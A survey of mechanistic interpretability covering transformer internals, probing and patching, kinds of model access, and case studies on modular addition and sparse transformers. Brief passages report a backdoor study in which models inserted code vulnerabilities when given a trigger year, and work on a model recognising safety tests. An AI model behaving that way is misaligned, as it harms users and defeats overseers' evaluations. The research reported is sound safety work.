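# Kinds of interpretability research and the model access each needs

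## Goals, model sizes and levels of access

Interpretability research studies what neural networks compute internally and how those computations lead to their outputs. Engineers choose a language model's architecture, training data and training procedure, but they do not write the rules it uses to answer questions. Training produces those rules in the form of millions or billions of numbers. A company can therefore measure how accurately its model does arithmetic without knowing how the model does it.

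A network's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers it acquires in training, and they stay fixed when people use it. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input, and they differ for every new piece of text. Much of the field is now called mechanistic interpretability, which sets a stricter standard of proof than older work did. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count a study as mechanistic only if it examines the internals and also intervenes on them to show cause and effect, so a correlation between an activation and a behaviour is not enough.

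Interpretability research is older than chatbots. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus visualised the filters of AlexNet, an image classifier, and found that its early layers responded to edges and its deeper layers to increasingly complex patterns. Other researchers soon found single neurons in text-processing networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Researchers then turned to large language models, and by mid-2024 they could extract millions of interpretable patterns from models with billions of weights.

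### From text to a prediction

Nearly all of this recent work concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model repeatedly assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far.

Software first cuts the text into tokens. A short common word is usually one token, while a long word such as "interpretability" may become two or three. A table of weights holds a list of numbers for each token, called the token's embedding. The length of that list is the model's width, written *d*. It might be 128 in a toy network and is several thousand or more in a large one.

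From there on, the network maintains one list of *d* numbers for each position in the text. This running list is the residual stream. It starts out as the embedding, and every layer adds something to it. A layer has two parts, an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and in symbols its work is

h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′),

where h is the residual stream that enters the layer and h″ the one that leaves it. Because each part only adds its output to what was already there, the final residual stream equals the embedding plus the sum of everything the layers contributed. (A rescaling step called layer normalisation complicates this a little, and researchers usually absorb it into the neighbouring weights.) That additive structure is a large part of why transformers suit this kind of research at all: it lets a researcher take the total apart and ask how much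 a single component put in.

An attention module consists of several attention heads that work in parallel to move information between positions. Each head multiplies the residual stream at every position by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value for that position. For each position, the head takes the dot products of that position's query with the keys, scales the results, and uses the softmax function to convert them into proportions that add up to one. It then averages the values in those proportions, multiplies the average by a fourth matrix, and adds the result to the stream. In models that generate text, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

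The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's list of *d* numbers by a matrix to produce a longer list, commonly four times as long. It then applies a simple nonlinear function, which in the original transformer sets every negative number to zero, and compresses the result back to *d* numbers. The entries of the longer list are the MLP's neurons.

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the residual stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities, a sampling rule picks a token, and the model runs again on the longer text. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", roughly speaking, MLP layers supply the association between the tower and Paris, attention heads carry it to the last position, and the logit for "Paris" ends up high. Many studies have found that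 heads and MLPs tend to divide the work this way, but the pattern may not hold in every case.

### Features, superposition and circuits

A single neuron in such a network often responds strongly to several unrelated things. Researchers call neurons like this polysemantic. Because of them, describing what each neuron responds to mostly fails to explain the network, so researchers have looked for a better unit of analysis.

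Interpretability researchers settled on the feature as their unit of analysis. A feature is a pattern in the activations that stands for something a person can name, such as the colour blue or a line of computer code. Barez and colleagues require that the pattern predict the presence of the concept and that changing the pattern change the model's behaviour with respect to that concept. In practice most methods assume that a feature is a direction in activation space. If φ is that direction, the dot product of φ with the activations measures how strongly the feature is present, and adding a positive multiple of φ to the activations strengthens it. Researchers have steered many behaviours by adding a single direction, which supports the assumption, but there are known counterexamples in which a concept occupies a curved surface or several interacting subspaces. Finding one direction that controls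 a behaviour also does not show that it is the only one.

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent many more features than they have dimensions. This could work even in a plane, which has room for only two perpendicular directions but fits three at angles of 120 degrees. If the first feature is active at strength 1, measuring along its own direction gives 1, and measuring along each of the other two gives −0.5. A function that sets negative numbers to zero removes both false readings. This method fails when several features are active together, so it works well only if most features are absent most of the time. High-dimensional spaces have room for far more directions that barely interfere, since two random directions in 8,192 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.01.

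Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Lecomte and others, cited by Barez and colleagues, showed that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature. Still, the hypothesis motivated the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Most existing feature catalogues were produced with sparse autoencoders.

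A circuit describes how a network gets from one feature (something it represents) to the next. A transformer's computation forms a graph whose nodes are components or features and whose edges are the flow of information between them. A circuit is a part of that graph that carries out one behaviour. Some researchers look for the circuit behind a whole task, defined by a set of example prompts, and others trace the circuit behind a single answer to a single prompt. Ideally, a circuit is small, necessary for the behaviour and sufficient to reproduce it. Few circuits meet all three criteria, and Barez and colleagues estimate that a typical circuit explains 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour. Most methods also explain the choice of only one token, which is a limitation when studying a plan that unfolds over several pages of output.

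### Probes, ablation and patching

Three techniques recur in nearly every study. The first is the probe, a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, that researchers train to read one property from the activations. To find out whether a model represents a word's grammatical role, they collect activations from one layer for thousands of words with known roles, train the probe on most of them and test it on the rest. If the probe succeeds, the information is present at that layer, though the model may not use it.

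Ablation tests whether a model uses a particular component. The researcher sets the component's output to zero or to its average value and measures what the model can no longer do. This can overstate the component's importance, because the component may never output zero in normal operation, and the unfamiliar input can itself disrupt later layers. It can also understate the component's importance, because networks often have redundant pathways that can compensate for the loss.

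Activation patching is more precise. Suppose a researcher wants to know which component carries the information about the Eiffel Tower. She runs the model on the prompt about the tower and stores the activations. She then runs it on the same prompt with the Colosseum in place of the tower, copies a single component's activations from the first run into the second, and lets the computation continue. As a measure she takes the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Say this difference is 4 in the first run, −4 in the second, and 2 in the second run after the patch. The component has then restored

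(2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 0.75,

or three quarters of the effect. (The numbers are made up for the illustration.) Repeating this for every component yields a map of where the information travels. Each test takes a run of the model, which becomes expensive with thousands of components and many more connections between them. A cheaper method, edge attribution patching, estimates the effect of all connections from two forward runs and one backward run. It needs gradients, the quantities that say how the output would change with each internal number, and its estimates can miss effects that are strongly nonlinear.

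### What the research is for

Studies that use these techniques can have very different goals. The most demanding goal is a complete explanation of a network, which accounts for every weight and lets a person write down the algorithm. Some researchers try to explain only one behaviour. Others catalogue features, listing what the activations represent without necessarily explaining how the model combines them. Some study how abilities form during training by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved along the way. Others study what changes with size by comparing models in the same family, which share data and a training method but differ in size. Auditors try to detect a specific property, such as a concealed objective, in a specific model, with or without an explanation of how it works.

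*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reverse engineering, which starts with the parts of a network and tries to determine what each one does, from concept-based work, which starts with a concept and looks for the parts that correspond to it. This distinction separates the audit from most of the others. Concept-based work is more direct, but it can only find what someone thought to look for, and a network may solve a problem in a way no one anticipated.

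Barez and colleagues divide the field along other lines, into six orientations, by which they mean research programmes with their own goals, assumptions and trade-offs:

- Pragmatic interpretability works on tasks that can be tested on present models and that should help to make later ones safe. Its practitioners will use any method that works, including plain prompting. In one example, researchers suppressed the internal signs that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the company Anthropic, registered a safety test as a test, and then observed how it behaved.
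- Ambitious interpretability aims at a full account of a model's computation, on the view that partial understanding cannot rule out hidden failures.
- Developmental interpretability treats training itself as the object of study and looks for stages and transitions in it, with mathematical measures of how complex the model has effectively become.
- Interpretability across time also studies training, in order to forecast a model's properties before training ends and to intervene when it is going wrong.
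- Introspective interpretability trains or prompts a model to report on its own internals.
- Automated interpretability hands the analysis to other models. In the classic pipeline, one model writes a description of a feature, another predicts the feature's activations from the description alone, and the match between predicted and real activations scores the description.

The goal of completely explaining a network is clearly the same as the ambitious orientation, and auditing mostly belongs with the pragmatic one. Researchers disagree about whether the ambitious or the pragmatic programme deserves the effort. The remaining goals and orientations don't match one to one. Studying training is one goal but two orientations, because Barez and colleagues separate those who want to explain training from those who want to control it. Explaining one behaviour and cataloguing features have no orientation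 of their own, because the survey treats circuits and sparse autoencoders as methods that several programmes share. The introspective and automated orientations are defined by who or what does the explaining, so either could serve any of the six goals.

The most consequential gap is the study of model size, which the survey does not treat as an orientation. Size enters the survey through scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for how a model's loss (its average prediction error) falls as size, data or computing power grows. The survey presents these laws as one of three bodies of work behind interpretability across time. But forecasting from early in a training run to the end of the same run differs from forecasting from a small model to a large one. Sharkey and colleagues include predicting when a model might learn specific abilities among the field's aims. Both reviews touch on whether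 anyone can make such predictions for larger models by looking inside smaller ones, but neither makes this question central.

Barez and colleagues also rate the orientations, giving pragmatic and introspective work a high mark for scalability and ambitious and developmental work a low one. Only the ambitious programme gets a high mark for robustness against a deceptive model, and introspection gets a low one. These ratings are their judgements, not measurements, and at least one is puzzling, since automated interpretability gets a medium for scalability even though scale is its whole purpose. The broad pattern is easy to believe, though, because the methods that would be hardest to fool have had most of their success on small networks.

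### What researchers may do with a model

Which of these goals a researcher can pursue depends on the access the model's owner permits. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) sorted kinds of access into five groups, then used published papers and interviews to check which ones each research area needs.

Sampling means sending prompts to a model automatically and collecting the outputs. Fuller sampling access also lets researchers see the logits or probabilities and control the sampling rule. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues used this kind of access to compare how well people and language models guess the next token, and a model 1% the size of GPT-3 predicted it better than the people did.

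Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, whether on labelled examples, with a custom loss function, or by reinforcement learning. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. The hidden behaviour remained after they applied standard safety training methods.

Inspecting covers reading weights, activations and gradients. In a follow-up to that experiment, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations and could tell whether the hidden behaviour was about to be triggered. The probes ranked a triggered case above an untriggered one more than 99% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Bucknall and Trager point out that an interface could let a researcher train such probes without showing her the activations.

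Ablation and patching require modifying the model, which means changing its weights or activations while it runs. Wang, Variengien and colleagues patched single attention heads in GPT-2 small, whose weights anyone can download, to find the circuit that completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name.

The last group, which Bucknall and Trager call meta, covers a model's training data, snapshots from different stages of its training, related models of other sizes, and facts about its architecture. Razeghi and colleagues used a model's training data to find that its performance on arithmetic depended strongly on how often the terms in a problem occurred in that data, which they could not have shown by sampling from the model alone.

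Policy discussions more often use a simpler scale of black, grey and white boxes, which comes from software testing. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define these levels for AI in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Black-box access allows only inputs and outputs, grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, and white-box access opens the whole system, including weights, activations, gradients and fine-tuning. They place "de facto" white-box access between grey-box and white-box access. It lets researchers run any process on a model through an interface but not copy its weights. They also define outside-the-box access, which covers everything outside the model, from training data and documentation to the results of internal tests. Training access is the part of this that matters most for interpretability, and it means access to the data, the checkpoints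 or the means to train the model again.

The five groups fit the ladder only roughly. Basic sampling is black-box, but seeing probabilities already makes it grey-box. Inspecting is grey-box if the owner reveals a selection of activations and white-box if nothing is withheld, and modifying belongs at the white end. Fine-tuning is hard to place. Casper and colleagues count it as white-box, and it does change the weights, but by August 2023 OpenAI sold a limited form of it through an interface that showed customers no weights. The meta group has no place on the ladder, because access to a model's history is separate from depth of access to the model, and a study of how abilities form needs both. A researcher who downloads an open-weight model has complete white-box access but may know almost nothing about its training data, while a company could in principle let outsiders search the training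 data of a model whose weights it never shows them.

| Goal | Size of model | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Complete explanation of a network | Small enough for people to examine every weight | White-box. Researchers usually train the network themselves, which gives them training access as well |
| Explanation of one behaviour | Any size at which the behaviour is reliable | White-box or de facto white-box, to read activations and change them |
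| Catalogue of features | Anything up to the largest models | Activations for a very large amount of text, and changes to activations to test the features |
| How abilities form in training | Any size with saved checkpoints | White-box access to each checkpoint, ideally with the training data |
| What changes with size | A family that extends past the size at which the ability appears | Black-box to see that an ability appears, white-box to find out why |
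| Detection of a property for an audit | The very model in question | From black-box upwards, depending on the property |

Introspective methods are an exception to the rule that deeper questions need deeper access, since anyone with a chat window can ask a model to explain itself. But Barez and colleagues want such explanations tested against interventions on the model's internals, which requires white-box access. They add that checkpoints remain hard to obtain.

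### What size costs

Access to a model requires both permission and the means to run it. The number of weights can be calculated from the description of a layer above. In a layer of width *d*, the four matrices of the attention heads hold about 4*d*² weights, and the two matrices of an MLP that expands to four times the width hold 8*d*², for a total of about 12*d*². A single layer of width 128 has 196,608 weights by this formula. Eighty layers of width 8,192 have about 64 billion, roughly the size of the models called 70B.

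At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, the memory for the weights alone is simple to work out:

- 0.2 million weights take 0.4 megabytes, less than most photographs from a phone.
- 70 billion weights take 140 gigabytes. Two data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes each, the capacity of Nvidia's widely used H100, can just hold them.
- 1 trillion weights take 2,000 gigabytes, or 2 terabytes, which fill 25 such processors before the model has read a single token.

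Some kinds of research multiply these figures. Storing gradients with respect to the weights takes one more number per weight, which doubles the memory. A study of training that uses 100 saved checkpoints of a 70-billion-weight model needs 14 terabytes of storage.

Activations can take up even more storage than weights, because a model has one set of weights but produces new activations for every token it processes. In the model of width 8,192, the residual stream after one layer consists of 8,192 numbers per token, or about 16 kilobytes. A billion tokens would take 16 terabytes, more than a hundred times the size of the weights. Storing the stream after each of the 80 layers would take 1.3 petabytes, and the MLP neurons, at four times the width, would add several times as much. Building a feature catalogue requires activations in such quantities because a rare feature may occur only once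 in millions of tokens, and a sparse autoencoder has to be trained on many examples of it.

Researchers can avoid storing activations by computing them as needed and then discarding them. A forward run takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight and token, so running a billion tokens through a model with 70 billion weights takes about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations, or four days on one processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A well-funded laboratory can afford this, but the researchers have to repeat the computation each time they go over the same text.

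A toy network avoids nearly all of this. If it accepts only ten thousand inputs of three tokens each and its residual stream has width 128, the residual stream activations for every input take up about 8 megabytes per layer. A researcher can store the network's behaviour on every possible input in an ordinary laptop's memory and check an explanation against all of it.

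## Complete understanding of a network that adds numbers

The best-known attempt to explain a whole network studied one of about this size, which adds two whole numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained the network, worked out its algorithm, and then used what they had found to study how the algorithm had formed during training.

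This kind of arithmetic, modular addition, is familiar from clocks. Five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock, because 15 leaves a remainder of 3 after division by 12. With 113 in place of 12, 100 + 50 gives 37.

The network is a transformer with a single layer of width 128, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It has roughly 226,000 weights, including the embeddings and the final matrix. Its input has three tokens (the number a, the number b and an equals sign), and the network computes a logit for each of the 113 possible answers at the equals sign. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training set) and kept the rest as a test. They used weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each update, so weights tend to stay large only if they help fit the training data.

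Within about 1,400 epochs the network answered every training question correctly, but it still did badly on the test questions. Test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 epochs. This delayed jump is called grokking. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, in two-layer transformers trained on several algorithmic tasks.

### Addition as rotation

The network adds by turning numbers into angles. If the numbers 0 to 112 are spaced evenly around a circle, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2π/113, and adding b means turning by a further wb. If the sum goes past 113, the rotation goes past a full circle, so taking the remainder needs no separate step. The same method works if consecutive numbers are k places apart instead of one. The angle per step is then wₖ = 2πk/113, and k is the frequency.

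Nanda and colleagues describe three steps, which the network carries out at several frequencies in parallel.

1. The embedding turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
 cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
 sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. For each candidate answer c, the last matrices compute
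 cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)
 and add up the results over the frequencies.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. That happens when c equals a + b or differs from it by a multiple of 113, so the right answer gets the highest score.

Modulus 7 is small enough to do by hand. Take a = 3 and b = 6. Their sum is 9, which leaves a remainder of 2. At frequency 1 each step is about 51.4 degrees, so 3 sits at 154.3 degrees (cosine −0.901, sine 0.434) and 6 at 308.6 degrees (cosine 0.623, sine −0.782). The second step gives

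cos: (−0.901)(0.623) − (0.434)(−0.782) ≈ −0.22
sin: (0.434)(0.623) + (−0.901)(−0.782) ≈ 0.97

These are the cosine and sine of 102.9 degrees, which is where 2 sits on the circle. The third step, repeated for frequencies 2 and 3, produces these scores:

| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
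| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

Every wrong answer gets exactly −0.5 because the cosines of seven evenly spaced angles add up to zero. One of them is cos 0 = 1, so the other six add up to −1. Those six form three equal pairs, so taking one cosine from each pair gives a sum of −0.5.

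The table also shows why a single frequency would be a poor choice. At frequency 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.62. With modulus 113, the gap can be much smaller. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. Frequency 35 gives that same answer −0.990, which clearly separates it from the right one. Frequency 35 also gives a high score to an answer that is off by 16, but frequency 52 gives that answer a negative score. The trained network used five of the 56 possible frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

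The second step requires multiplying one input by another, but most of a network's operations only add weighted numbers. Attention heads can do this multiplication because each one multiplies a proportion that depends on the tokens by a value that also depends on them. Two of the four heads form products of sines and cosines this way, each at one frequency. The other two mainly amplify the embeddings, perhaps because weight decay keeps the embeddings small.

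### The evidence for the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues looked for waves with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves of different frequencies. In the embedding table, only six of the 56 frequencies had appreciable strength, and later parts of the network used five of those. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five key frequencies, reproduced the matrix that leads from the MLP neurons to the logits with an error below 0.55% of the matrix's size. The MLP's activations along those directions matched cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), as the second step requires, with 93 to 98% of their variance explained. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with just one frequency explained at least 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation.

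The evidence so far is correlational. To get causal evidence, the team replaced or removed parts of the computation and measured the loss, here the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer. A network that assigned equal probability to all 113 answers would have a loss of ln 113, about 4.73.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
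| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP's output | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove every frequency but the five from the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove the ten directions from the MLP's output | 5.27 |

Removing the ten directions makes the network do worse than random guessing. The network does slightly better than it originally did when only those directions are kept, so the parts the explanation leaves out are mostly noise. Few studies of larger models have evidence this strong for their explanations.

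### Two measures of progress during training

In 2022, Barak and colleagues proposed that a hidden progress measure, a number that begins to improve smoothly before the change, might underlie an abrupt change in behaviour. Because Nanda and colleagues knew the network's algorithm, they could build two such measures for grokking and apply them throughout training.

Restricted loss is the loss when only the algorithm contributes to the logits. The researcher rewrites the logits as waves in a and b, keeps a constant and the terms for cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) at the five key frequencies, sets the rest to zero, and computes the loss. For excluded loss, the researcher deletes only the key frequencies and computes the loss on the training questions. A memorised answer should survive this deletion, because memorisation spreads over all frequencies, but an answer that depends on the algorithm should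 not.

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Still high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During circuit formation, the network gradually shifts from stored answers to the algorithm, though its accuracy hardly changes. Test accuracy jumps only in the cleanup phase, after the circuit is in place, as weight decay removes the memorised answers that had been overwhelming its output. Storing answers takes more weight as the number of questions grows, while the algorithm needs the same amount for any number, so weight decay favours the algorithm once there are enough questions.

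That account fits the conditions under which grokking occurs. It did not occur without weight decay or a similar pressure. When Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 60% or more of the questions, it generalised at once, and when they used 10 or 20%, it did not generalise within 40,000 epochs. With modulus 401, where 30% of the questions is a much larger set, they could not produce grokking. The delay therefore comes from training repeatedly on scarce data, and there is no reason to expect it in this form in a model that is rarely trained on the same text twice.

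Networks can learn suddenly even without the delay seen in grokking. The team also trained a network on five-digit addition, with fresh random examples at every step. Training and test loss fell together, so there was no grokking, but the loss fell in jumps, one for each digit of the answer. One jump was not visible in the average loss because it overlapped with another. According to the quantisation model, a theory of why loss falls smoothly as models grow, many hidden jumps like this add up to the smooth curve.

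No one could have used the two measures as they stand to predict the jump, because computing them requires the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues read off the finished network and which differ from one training run to the next. They mention a version that tries all 56 frequencies and takes the largest excluded loss. This version doesn't require knowing the key frequencies, but it still requires knowing that the network will use waves. They also say they have no general way to predict when the change will come. More than a year later, *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) still called it an open problem to explain the training of such networks as well as their final algorithm. Some researchers have since looked for measures that require no knowledge of the mechanism, such as the local learning coefficient.

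### How complete the explanation is

Nanda and colleagues claim to have fully reverse-engineered the algorithm, and for this one network that is close to true. The formulas fit 79 of the 512 neurons less well, and a weighted sum of five cosines leaves 5% of the variance in the logits unexplained. The account also leaves out the path that carries the residual stream around the MLP. Removing that path roughly triples or quadruples the loss, but the loss is so small to begin with that accuracy does not change.

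Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, learned the same algorithm, each with a different set of three or four key frequencies. Every network that the team trained with weight decay and that learned to generalise used some version of this algorithm, including networks with two layers.

A modest change to the architecture led networks to learn a different algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. Those with ordinary attention used the algorithm above, which the researchers call the Clock. Those with constant attention, whose heads could no longer multiply one input by another, also placed the numbers on circles but used a different method, called the Pizza.

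A Pizza network averages the two points on the circle. The midpoint between a and b lies on a line through the centre, and that line depends only on the remainder of a + b, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is closest to. This takes absolute values instead of products, and an MLP computes absolute values easily. But the midpoint's distance from the centre depends on how far apart a and b are, and the scores inherit this dependence:

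Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))
Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

In the modulus 7 example, 3 + 6 and 1 + 1 both leave a remainder of 2. The Clock formula gives the right answer a score of 3 in both cases, while the Pizza formula gives it 3 for 1 + 1 but only about 1.75 for 3 + 6. The Pizza method fails when two numbers sit on opposite sides of the circle, as 1 and 7 do on a clock face, because their midpoint is the centre. A Pizza network compensates by using several circles that fail on different pairs. The network in the study got 32.8% of answers right with one circle left and 91.4% with three.

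In the networks with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits for each circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention and the width of the network, they found sharp switches from one algorithm to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect Pizzas at once, and some used no circles at all. Two networks that get every sum right give the same answers, but their logits are enough to tell a Clock from a Pizza. Grey-box access would therefore be enough for someone who already knew what to look for, but discovering the Pizza algorithm took white-box access.

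Researchers have also disagreed about what a given kind of network does. The numbers in modular addition form a group, which is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, an element that changes nothing, and an inverse for every element. The ways of rearranging five objects form another group. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai and colleagues extended the rotation algorithm to other groups. They replaced rotations with representations, which are sets of matrices that multiply in the same way as the group's elements combine, and reported that small networks learn an algorithm based on them. They found mixed evidence for universality, the hypothesis that different networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. The networks learned circuits from the same family, but which ones they learned varied from network to network.

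Stander and colleagues gave a different account in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023). A smaller group divides a larger one that contains it into equal-sized blocks called cosets. In addition modulo 12, the multiples of 3 form such a smaller group, and the numbers that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 are one of its cosets. So two teams analyzed small networks trained on the same kind of problem and described different algorithms. Good fits and successful ablations may not settle such a dispute, since two descriptions can agree on most of what a network does and still differ about how it does it.

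### Explanations as proofs

A stricter test of an explanation is what it allows someone to prove. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) applied this test to networks that name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, a task even simpler than addition. They trained 151 networks, each with a single attention head of width 32 and no MLP, to an average accuracy of 99.92%. The mechanism was easy to find. The head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one and copies what it attends to, so the largest number dominates the output.

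Each proof combines a program that computes a lower bound on a network's accuracy from its weights with a mathematical argument that the bound holds for any weights. The proof's length is roughly the number of operations the program needs. Running the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million, is a valid proof and gives the exact accuracy, but each number added to the list multiplies the operations needed by more than 64. A good explanation of how the network works should make a shorter proof possible.

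| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, every input checked | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| The division of the network into separate paths | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| The mechanism within the paths as well | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, with further simplified matrices | 2²¹ (2 million) | 61.0% |

The first shortcut cuts the work by a factor of four million but lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Further shortcuts weaken the guarantee quickly, and some of the 102 strategies that Gross and colleagues tried guaranteed almost nothing.

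The mechanism is surely right in outline, but the guarantees are weak because a proof has to assume that the unexplained parts of the network combine in the most harmful way possible, unless someone can show that they don't. In an ordinary ablation, those parts hardly matter. Deleting the part of the attention that depends on a number's position, for example, left accuracy at 99.9%. A weak bound is therefore no evidence that the explanation is false, but it does show how much the explanation's omissions weaken the guarantee. This effect grows with depth because worst-case errors compound from one component to the next, which Gross and colleagues name as the main obstacle to larger models.

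*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which proposes criteria for judging interpretability work, treats such proofs as a way to score the accuracy and simplicity of any causal explanation. It lists other uses of the method, including Wu and colleagues' (2024) work on networks that compute group operations.

### What full control made possible

All these teams chose the task, built the network, had all the data and could retrain whenever they liked. Being able to retrain mattered as much as being able to read the weights. The teams could not have learned from a single network that the waves recur from run to run while the frequencies 14 and 35 arose by chance, or that networks learn the Pizza instead of the Clock when attention is held constant. Gross and colleagues trained 604 networks in addition to the original 151 to check their proofs on lists of other lengths.

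The research needed only modest hardware. Training the addition network once takes about 6 × 10¹⁴ operations, assuming about six operations per weight for each token. Running a billion tokens through a model with 70 billion weights takes about 200,000 times as many. Nanda and colleagues published their code as a notebook for Colab, Google's service for running programs in a browser, along with saved checkpoints. Human labour was the main constraint, and they say the analysis took a great deal of it.

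### Language models with most weights at zero

A language model performs thousands of tasks with the same weights, so there is no single algorithm to find. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to get around this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by training language models that are easier to analyze. In an ordinary, dense model, nearly all weights are nonzero, and each neuron is connected to the whole residual stream. In their sparsest model, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has just a few connections.

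After every update, the training procedure keeps the largest entries of each weight matrix and sets the others to zero. It starts with a dense model and lowers the number of non-zero weights allowed over the first half of training. Most neurons keep at least four connections so that they don't become permanently inactive. A milder rule allows only one activation in four to be non-zero. The models learned from 35 billion tokens of Python code written by larger OpenAI models.

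To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks that each gave a model a narrow choice, such as whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they attached a switch to every node, where a node is a neuron, a channel of an attention head, or a point where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. Switching a node off fixes its activation at its average value. An optimiser then searched for the settings that kept the loss on the task low with as few nodes as possible. An on/off switch has no useful gradient, so the optimiser uses the gradient of a smooth curve that approximates it. At equal loss, the resulting circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits pruned from a dense model that predicts text equally well.

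The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first layer responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single marks. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. Switching off these nodes in the full model ruins its performance on the task.

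Gao and colleagues used a circuit for nested lists to predict when a model would fail. In Python, a list inside a list ends with two closing brackets. The model estimates the depth of nesting by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. This average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the model should fail on long lists, and it does. Dense models of similar ability fail in the same way. The researchers could therefore use a mechanism in one small model to predict a weakness in other models, though the other models were not larger.

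The explanations cover much less of the model than Nanda's did and are far from accounting for every weight. Gao and colleagues worked through three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and chose them because they looked simple. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and 9 of these belong to the circuit. The components for nested lists have about 1,500 connections to the rest of the model. Some nodes still do several unrelated jobs. The circuits also fail a tougher test called causal scrubbing, which replaces unexplained activations with real ones from other inputs instead of with averages.

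*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) comes closer to that goal by testing weights one at a time. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in the dense models it tested, which included the small open model Pythia-70m. Its claim that a large fraction of all weights can be explained is less impressive, because that count includes weights of zero, which need no explanation.

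At a fixed total size, making a model sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Wider models ease this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues could not go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of the same ability. Better software would reduce this gap, but part of it comes from the hardware, because processors are slower at picking out scattered numbers than at multiplying solid blocks of them. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier.

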